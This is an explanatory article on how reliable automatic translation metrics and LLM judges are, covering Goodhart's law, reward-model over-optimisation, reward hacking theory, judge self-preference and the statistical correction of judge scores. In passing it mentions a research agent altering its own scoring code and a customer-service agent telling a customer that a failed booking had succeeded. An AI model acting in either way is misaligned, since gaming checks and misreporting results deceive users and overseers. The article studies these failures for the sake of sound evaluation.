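WMT still relies on people for its official ranking of translation systems. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published an automatic ranking first, but warned that it might favour systems that use automatic metrics to choose among their own translations. They described human evaluation as more reliable and said it would replace the automatic results. WMT (2026) again specified human evaluation for the 2026 competition. It also continued its task for automatic evaluators, with more emphasis on judging translations in context.

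### Have metrics caught up with human raters?

Human raters disagree with one another, so no metric can be expected to match one person's scores perfectly. For the language pairs rated with ESA, Lavie and colleagues collected two human ratings of each translation. Researchers can therefore check whether an automatic evaluator agrees with one rater more closely than the other rater does.

A metric can agree with one rater better than a second rater does, yet still track the raters' shared view of quality less closely than the average of several raters. Suppose each rater's score is that shared view plus an independent error with the same variance. Two raters would then correlate at 0.5, and each would correlate with the shared view at 0.71. A metric that correlates with the shared view at 0.75 would correlate with a single rater at 0.53, which is higher than the correlation between two raters.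 But the average of four raters would correlate with the shared view at 0.89.

The result also depends on the task. At WMT, automatic systems were still significantly worse than people at marking the exact location and severity of each error. A metric may therefore predict the overall score a person gives well but be unable to find the errors that should justify it.

The comparison also doesn't show that the raters' shared view is right. If hurried raters tend to overlook the same subtle mistranslation, a metric trained on their scores can learn not to penalize it. The metric would then agree with the raters more closely than a professional translator who spotted the error would.

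## Does a metric stay accurate once systems are optimised against it?

A metric that matches human judgements on ordinary outputs may stop matching them once a team optimises against it. This problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How much accuracy a metric loses depends on what kind of errors it makes and how strongly selection or training favours high scores.

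### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can fail when optimised: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart affects every metric that contains some random error, because the highest scores are partly due to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is usually not the best.

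*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers to illustrate two other mechanisms. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship stops holding outside its usual range. If longer answers are better across the range that people have rated, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a system trained on it may then write answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. In causal Goodhart, the metric rewards a feature that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, if longer answers are better only because informative answers need more words, padding an answer raises its score without making it more informative.

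In adversarial Goodhart, someone or something deliberately manipulates the metric, as when a research agent alters its own scoring code.

### Choosing the best of 100

A simple calculation shows how much random error matters. Suppose a system writes 100 answers to a question and a metric picks the best one. Each answer has a true quality V, and the metric gives it a score U = V + E, where E is the metric's error. V and E are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between score and true quality is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. This is equivalent to a Kendall's τ of 0.5, which is better than AutoMetrics achieved on any of its five tasks.

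The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning answer's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Its expected true quality follows from a formula that Gao and Hilton's team also use:

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

Here both variances are 1, so the expected true quality is half the score, or 1.77. The other half is luck.

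Selection still helped a great deal. An average answer has a quality of 0, and even a perfect metric would have picked an answer with a quality of only 2.51. But reporting the winner's score as its quality would overstate that quality by a factor of two. With a τ of 0.3, which is more typical of open-ended tasks, the winner's expected quality would be about 1.14.

Choosing from more answers widens the gap between score and quality. With 10,000 answers, the winner's expected score is 5.45 and its expected quality is 2.72. Expected quality still rises, though, and under these assumptions it never falls, no matter how many answers there are to choose from.

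### When rare errors take over

That reassuring result depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely unlikely. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large errors do occur.

Suppose instead that a metric measures quality perfectly on 999 of every 1,000 answers. On the remaining one, a fault adds from dozens to many thousands of points, regardless of quality. The table compares this metric with the one above.

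| Answers to choose from | Quality with a perfect metric | Quality with normal errors | Quality with rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 0 |

The faulty metric is the better choice for selecting from 100 answers, because most sets of that size contain no fault. Among 10,000 answers, about ten receive a bonus, and the metric ranks the one with the largest bonus first, although its quality is no better than average. An ordinary audit could easily miss the problem, since a random sample of 100 labelled answers has a 90% chance of containing no fault.

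Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a metric's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of outputs that score above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than quality has, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring outputs.

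Developers often try to limit such damage by keeping a trained system close to the original one. They measure the distance between the two with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained and original systems produce output x. Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for KL.

Kwa and his co-authors show that this KL penalty is unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed. A system can behave normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. This can make its average reward arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. For example, raising the frequency of one output from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 to the KL divergence. If that output scores 100,000, the average score rises by about 100.

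The two small open reward models they tested did not seem to have this weakness. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary responses were roughly normally distributed. A test on random text gave a less clear result. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average reward.

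Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't prove that optimisation is safe. The favourable theorems also assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. A bounded scale, such as 1 to 5, prevents runaway rewards, but a bad output can still get the top score.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A safer proxy would be one that can never lead a system astray, however hard anyone optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when this is possible. They write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

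J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice about each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

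The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. Its proxy reward is 0.4 and its true reward is 1.4. Another policy never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time, so its proxy and true rewards are both 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

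Skalse's team prove that this is a general problem. If a system can use any random mixture of actions, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. This also holds if the system only uses policies that are close to the best or almost free of randomness. But if the system chooses from a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

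This definition is strict, because a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no training process would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive. A hackable proxy may still work well in practice, especially under limited optimisation. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee for an imperfect metric used to train a flexible system, so researchers have to measure how far each metric can be optimised before it becomes inaccurate.

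### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022, using GPT-3 models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's scores.

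They tried two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Writing d for √KL, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − bd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The gold score first rises and then falls, even while the proxy score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation.

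To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative to zero:

a − 2bd = 0, so d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b).

For best-of-n, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best d determines the best number of answers, n. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 (invented values). The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. It would be 1.18 with 100 answers and 1.16 with 60,000. In this example, stopping at 100 would save most of the computation and lower the gold score only slightly.

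The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and it did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance.

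They interpret b as reflecting the reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs, and think random error mostly affects a. Random error like that in the best-of-100 example could not have made the gold score fall.

The formula also gives some support to replacing the evaluator during a search. Suppose a team retrains the reward model on fresh human labels k times, at equal intervals. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

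b × d × log k.

Gao and his co-authors predicted that retraining would reduce the damage from unfamiliar outputs but not the loss from random error. They did not test this, and they expected the prediction to fail if the intervals between rounds of retraining became too short. Their curves also leave out any difference between the gold model and real people. They did not expect GPT-3 models to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

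### What later work has changed

Later work has extended these curves to other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that direct alignment methods also over-optimise, even though they train a system on human preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality, the reinforcement learning formula fits the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

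The 2022 experiments also left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed quality, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the limit on KL. If K is the smaller term, more optimisation helps. Once log M is smaller, only more labels can raise the limit, and they raise it very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the theoretical maximum by only about 40%. For best-of-n, where KL is roughly log n, the number of answers worth choosing from grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

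They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found each proxy's best result from choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which is correct. The square root of log M fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

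The gold model was again a substitute for people, so the exact curve for human judgement remains unknown. Aouad and colleagues also assumed that the comparisons were chosen in advance. A search might use labels more efficiently if people judged the outputs that its metric scores highest.

### Why overall correlation misleads about selection

A metric can also disappoint when it chooses between only a few answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would consider good enough. Landesberg then measured how much the judge's choices improved on random ones:

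recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice).

Recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% expected from random choice.

An overall correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy question have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is 0.95, but the judge prefers the worse answer to each question.

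In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Removing those differences lowered the correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.47 to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of pairs, which made selection even harder.

Having the judge compare answers in pairs helped. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%, although 500 of the pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four answers and limited computation, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

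Better judges narrowed the gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations, but the overall correlation was still higher for all five judges tested. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had an overall correlation of 0.87, a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%.

A judge can score well on an easy test set even if it is poor at choosing between similar answers. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main comparison, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at choosing between similar answers. In a pilot where one system wrote all the answers, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was only 2.2%, but the pilot covered only 24 prompts. The reference scores are also an imperfect measure of quality, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may not be mistakes.

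AutoMetrics chooses its weights by how well scores follow ratings across all outputs, so its search could favour a metric that detects easy requests over one that detects good answers. If a team wants to use the metric to select answers, Landesberg's results suggest fitting and checking it on several similar answers to each request.

### Choosing translations by metric

In machine translation, human raters can check whether a metric stays accurate once systems are optimised against it. In a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system generates many translations of a sentence, and a metric scores each one using the others as references. The system then outputs the translation with the best average score.

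Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, did this with 128 Gemini 1.0 Pro translations of each sentence. They compared the results with greedy decoding, which builds one translation by picking the most likely next word at each step and uses no metric. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs. The first three metrics are trained, while chrF and BLEU are formulas that measure text overlap.

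| Metric used to choose | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 25.8 |

Every metric used to choose translations gave its own choices the best score. Choosing by MetricX more than halved the MetricX error score and also improved the XCOMET-XXL score, but BLEU fell by almost a third. These scores alone can't show whether the translations got better, because metrics like BLEU, which measure overlap with a reference translation, can give good translations low scores.

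Kovacs and his co-authors had people mark the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations by a single metric generally produced no improvement over greedy decoding. In four cases the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse, even though they scored significantly better on other trained metrics. Testing with a different metric from the one used for selection is therefore not enough if the two metrics are similar.

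One Chinese sentence said a seller had not yet shipped an item and could do so in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation that wrongly said the item was out of stock. XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect score, but the human rater marked a serious error in meaning.

Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen using a single metric. The researchers suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency, which leaves less to gain now that language models write fluently. Only one person rated each translation, and all the candidates came from one model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

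Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. They used COMET to choose among 20 translations from a different model. For most English-to-Chinese sentences, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction, but for about a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Without interference, a difference that large between two systems would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. COMET scores were similarly distorted relative to human ratings.

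Selecting outputs with an LLM judge can also raise the judge's score while other metrics fall. When the LLM judge Prometheus 2 chose Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

Interference was milder when a metric only selected training data. Pombal's team trained small models on 80,000 examples that different metrics had picked from a pool of 10 million. Each metric favoured the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics scored all of these models above one trained on a random sample. This fits the idea that a metric causes less interference when it affects outputs only indirectly.

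Pombal and colleagues also built a correction. It learns from systems that did not use the metric how that metric's scores normally relate to those of other metrics. It then predicts what score a system that did use the metric would have received without interference. The corrected scores ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs, without needing new human ratings. But the correction depends on the other metrics remaining less biased, so a team that optimised against all of them could not rely on it.

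### Ensembles and shared errors

Human raters gave the highest ratings to translations chosen by an ensemble, which picked the translation with the best average rank across several metrics. They rated these translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that each metric has different biases, so a bad translation that scores well on one is less likely to score well on the others.

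Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection this gives. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If their errors are independent, four judges cut the error variance to a quarter of one judge's. If ρ is 0.5, they cut it only to 62.5%, and no number of judges can get it below 50%. In the best-of-100 example, expected quality was 1.77 with one judge. It would be 2.24 with four judges whose errors were independent, but only 1.97 if ρ were 0.5. In one test of four real judges, Afrin and Shihab estimate that the panel was worth only about 1.5 independent judges.

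Disagreement between the judges does not reveal how much error they share. If every judge gives a bad answer the same extra points, they agree perfectly and are all wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can never separate a shared error from true quality, because adding the same bonus to every judge's error has the same effect on the scores as raising the answer's quality. If all the judges favoured text written by language models, their scores alone could not reveal it. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or a mechanical check. That evidence must also be accurate, because random mistakes in a single reference look exactly like an error that all the judges share.

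They also put a limit on how far selection can inflate the score. If errors have light tails, the expected overstatement for the best of K answers is at most

√(2v log K),

where v measures the spread of the error in the average score, leaving aside any constant bias for that prompt. The limit rises slowly but never levels off. It also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, provided the errors stay equally well behaved as the search proceeds. It does not cover full co-evolution, where training changes the system and the evaluator together and that condition can fail.

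In a test on 120 school mathematics problems, five judges chose among 32 answers that a very small language model had written for each problem. Selecting by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems. A perfect judge would have reached only about 37%, because none of the 32 answers to the remaining problems was correct. Compared with using one judge, averaging greatly reduced the overstatement of scores but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly beat a plain average.

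Afrin and Shihab also tried to use real data to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error. With 80 pairs of answers to learn from, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

Adding a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with classifier-like models that choose from a list of permitted verdicts. On criteria with graded scores, the two kinds agreed more with each other than with people. Passing uncertain cases from one to the other gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, because they mostly made their errors on the same cases. The best translation ensemble combined trained metrics with overlap formulas, which probably share fewer errors.

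## What happens when the judge shares the errors of what it judges?

Combining several judges helps less when they all make the same mistakes. The problem is worse when a judge makes the same mistakes as the system it scores, because it then passes outputs it should reject. This can easily happen when the same language model writes and grades the outputs, or when the grader was trained on similar text to the writer. People and AI systems can also exploit a judge's weaknesses deliberately, but shared errors distort scores even when no one does.

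### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets 80 right and model B gets 90 right. Nobody has an answer key, so a third model judges them. The judge answers the questions itself, getting 70 right, and marks each of their answers correct if it matches its own.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 90 |
| Expected score if the judge's errors are random | 62 | 66 |
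| Score if the judge shares the models' errors | 90 | 80 |

With random errors, both scores are much too low, but B is still ahead, and asking more questions would make that ranking more certain. In the last row, the judge is right only on questions that both models get right. When A gives a wrong answer, the judge gives the same one and marks A as correct. The judge therefore marks B's ten extra correct answers as wrong, which puts B behind A, and asking more questions would make that wrong ranking more certain.

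In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that such a judge always reverses the ranking when there are two possible answers. They also tested real models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate, supplied the answer key for the ten best models, the ranking changed a great deal. An artificial judge that was only 60% accurate but made its mistakes at random left the ranking almost intact.

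A high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge ranks systems correctly. If a judge agrees with the truth on 85% of each system's outputs, its score for a system can be up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could misrank two systems whose true scores differ by almost 30 points. To guarantee the right order for systems 2 points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

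Where a judge's errors fall can matter more than how many it makes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) used LLM judges to help choose between rules for deciding which answers to trust. On one group of answers, a judge's scores and human grades favoured different rules. Shuffling the judge's errors at random among comparable answers, which kept the number of errors the same, led to the wrong choice in only 8.2% of the shuffles.

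Different kinds of judge can make many of the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a classifier-like judge made 92 errors on HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions. In those cases, three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone cannot separate a shared error from quality has a counterpart for comparisons, which holds even when researchers know which bias to look for. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that prefer elaborate answers. Apart from any bias towards the answer shown first, the chance that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* in their model depends on

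(θ_a + c·x_a) − (θ_b + c·x_b),

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, and c is the strength of the bias. The comparisons reveal only the sum θ + cx. If elaborate answers seem 2 points better, they may really be better, or the judge may have a bias of 2.

Researchers can find out which is true by writing the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, which changes x but not θ. They can also use trusted labels. In these experiments, ten or more were enough to check whether correcting for the bias would help. Llama 3.1 8B found only half of the five best answers in sets of 30, and a correction raised this to 82%. But Xu and colleagues had built those sets so that elaborate answers were no better than plain ones. On two other benchmarks, where longer answers tended to be better, the same correction removed real differences in quality and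 made the results worse. Among the 15 judges they tested, this bias was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones.

### Self-preference in 20 models

Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs, is hard to measure because a strong model that picks its own answer may be right. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by comparing only answers of similar quality.

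Researchers had 20 models answer the same 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer both times.

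They needed a baseline because some models are more consistent than others. Each model therefore also compared equally good answers by two other models, and the researchers counted how often it chose a particular one of them both times. Self-preference is

β = share of own answers chosen − baseline share.

| Model | Own answer chosen both times | Baseline | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
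| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. A judge biased against its own answers is also unreliable, because it would underrate any system built on the same model.

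Even models that were good at recognising quality were often not neutral. Thirteen models chose the better answer in at least 80% of pairs where the scores were far apart. Six of them had a β above 0.08, four had a β below −0.08, and three were in between.

The main weakness of this study is that it used scores from two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini, to determine which answers were equally good. Those scores correlated at only 0.66, although the resulting classification matched the judgement of three human experts on about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs. If GPT-5 and Gemini score answers too low for something LongCat does well, some of LongCat's apparent bias could be accurate judgement.

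The baseline also can't fully separate self-preference from a preference for a certain style. If a model rates numbered lists highly and uses them more than other models do, it will choose its own answers more often without recognising them as its own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with models from the same family. If a team uses the same model as writer and judge, the scores will be too high in either case.

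One way to reduce self-preference bias is to have the judge compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then pick the answer that wins on most of them. This lowered the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, though more than half of the improvement came from LongCat. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

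A team can avoid self-preference by using an unrelated model as the judge, but this does not remove a preference for machine-written text in general. Iacob and colleagues tried to counter that broader preference by rewarding reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers.

### Overrating answers without a reference

Shared errors of fact are harder to avoid. A judge without a reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will probably accept a false claim that it would also make.

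Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, examined this in three languages. They first tested what the judges knew about the task, then measured how their verdicts changed when the prompt included a reference answer and when that answer moved elsewhere in the prompt. As the title says, judges can be too generous without a reference. Similarly, scores in Lin's experiment with exam questions rose when the judges no longer had the official answers.

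Generous scores also leave less room to separate good answers from bad ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts. Without reference answers, their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and the same judge often gave the same response different ratings on different runs. Averaging repeated ratings would reduce the variation between runs but not the clustering.

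### Failed agent runs that read well

An agent's run can sound successful even though the task failed. In one example, a customer-service agent tried to book a flight, and the booking system replied that the payment amount did not add up. The agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and an LLM judge passed the run with high confidence.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) call this over-crediting in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. Their system, RubricForge, searches for a rubric that reduces it. The system learns from runs whose outcomes a program has already checked. The finished rubric can then judge runs where such a check would be impossible or harmful, for example because it would require issuing a real refund.

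The search starts from a general hand-written rubric. A judge applies it to some of the labelled runs, and a language model reads the runs the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes. The model rewrites the rubric to describe visible evidence of success or failure, such as an unresolved error message. The search keeps a rewrite only if it agrees with the outcomes of a separate set of runs at least as often as the best rubric so far. After about 200 judgements, the search freezes the best rubric.

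Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was both the agent and the judge, so the two had similar blind spots. The researchers used 111 labelled runs from τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks, to find a rubric. They then tested it on 62 other runs, 52 of which had failed.

| Judge | Failed runs passed (of 52) | Successful runs passed (of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 9 | 2 | 72.6% |
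| General rubric with four labelled examples | 17 | 3 | 61.3% |
| RubricForge | 6 | 2 | 77.4% |
| Fail every run | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |

The drop from nine false passes to six is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. It is also too small to rule out chance. The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three runs, and if they were equally good, all three differences would favour the same rubric about a quarter of the time. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

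The researchers argue that false passes matter most, because they can lead a company to release a broken agent, while a false failure only requires another attempt. That is reasonable for a final check before release, but this judge also rejected eight of the ten successful runs, so a search that relied on it would discard most of its good candidates. Of the eight runs it passed, only two had succeeded.

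The last row of the table shows why accuracy is a poor guide here. Marking every run as a failure is more accurate than using either rubric, although it doesn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity* and likewise warn that raw agreement overstates how well judges tell good outputs from bad ones, because it includes agreement by chance.

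### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels can correct a judge's average score even if nobody knows which biases it has. The standard method is prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large number of outputs, people label a small random sample, and the labelled sample shows how far the judge is off on average. Let *s* be the human verdict on an output and *j* the judge's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The estimated pass rate is

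average of *j* on the unlabelled outputs + average of (*s* − *j*) on the labelled outputs.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. On 200 labelled ones, it passes 82% and people pass 71%. The judge's pass rate is 11 points too high on the labelled sample, so the estimated human pass rate for the unlabelled outputs is 80 − 11 = 69%. This is lower than the 71% from the labels alone because the judge passed slightly more of the labelled outputs than the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly easier.

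The judge's bias cancels on average, since

E[*j*] + E[*s* − *j*] = E[*s*].

However, the correction comes from a small sample, so it adds random error of its own. With a poor judge, the result can be less precise than using the human labels alone. A weight *w* fixes this by controlling how much the judge counts:

estimate = average *s* on labelled + *w* × (average *j* on unlabelled − average *j* on labelled).

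Setting *w* to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. With *n* labels and an unlimited number of unlabelled outputs, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(*s*) − 2*w* Cov(*s*, *j*) + *w*² Var(*j*)] / *n*.

The best weight is *w* = Cov(*s*, *j*) / Var(*j*). Substituting it gives

Var(*s*) × (1 − *r*²) / *n*,

where *r* is the correlation between the human's and the judge's verdicts. Human labels alone give a variance of Var(*s*)/*n*, so the judge makes each label worth 1/(1 − *r*²) labels.

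| Correlation *r* | Variance that remains | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.71 | 50% | about 200 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |

The gain is slightly smaller when the number of unlabelled outputs is limited. With 100 labels and 900 unlabelled outputs, a correlation of 0.71 makes each label worth 1.8 labels, compared with 2 if unlabelled outputs were unlimited.

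A judge can agree with the true outcome often and still be of little use. The RubricForge judge agreed on 77.4% of the τ-bench test runs, but the correlation between its verdicts and the true outcomes was only 0.09. For a team estimating the agent's success rate, using this judge would help about as much as having less than 1% more labels.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts on a random sample, no unbiased method can beat this one if researchers know nothing about the judge's error rates beyond what the sample shows. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the rates at which a judge passes good and bad outputs into the estimate. Reliable outside knowledge of those rates could save more labels, but the rates may change when a new system produces different kinds of errors.

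### The twice-the-data theorem

How much a judge can save depends on how it compares with the model it judges. Let *b* be the share of the model's answers that are correct and *A* the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. The theorem's premise is that the judge is no more accurate than the model, but at least as good as a coin toss:

0.5 ≤ *A* ≤ *b*.

Dorner and colleagues prove that *r*² is then at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels.

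Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes at least ten mistakes when trying to find the ten wrong ones. At best, it fails all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones, so an answer it fails is as likely to be right as wrong. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.67, which makes each true label, combined with the judge's verdicts, worth 1.8 true labels used alone.

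The general argument takes four steps.

1. Replace each verdict with *g*, the probability that an answer is correct given that verdict. This does not change *r*². If *M* is the average squared difference between *g* and the truth, then *r*² = 1 − *M* / (*b*(1 − *b*)).
2. Let *A′* be the average probability that *g* assigns to the true outcome. Because *g* is a correct probability, *A′* = 1 − 2*M*.
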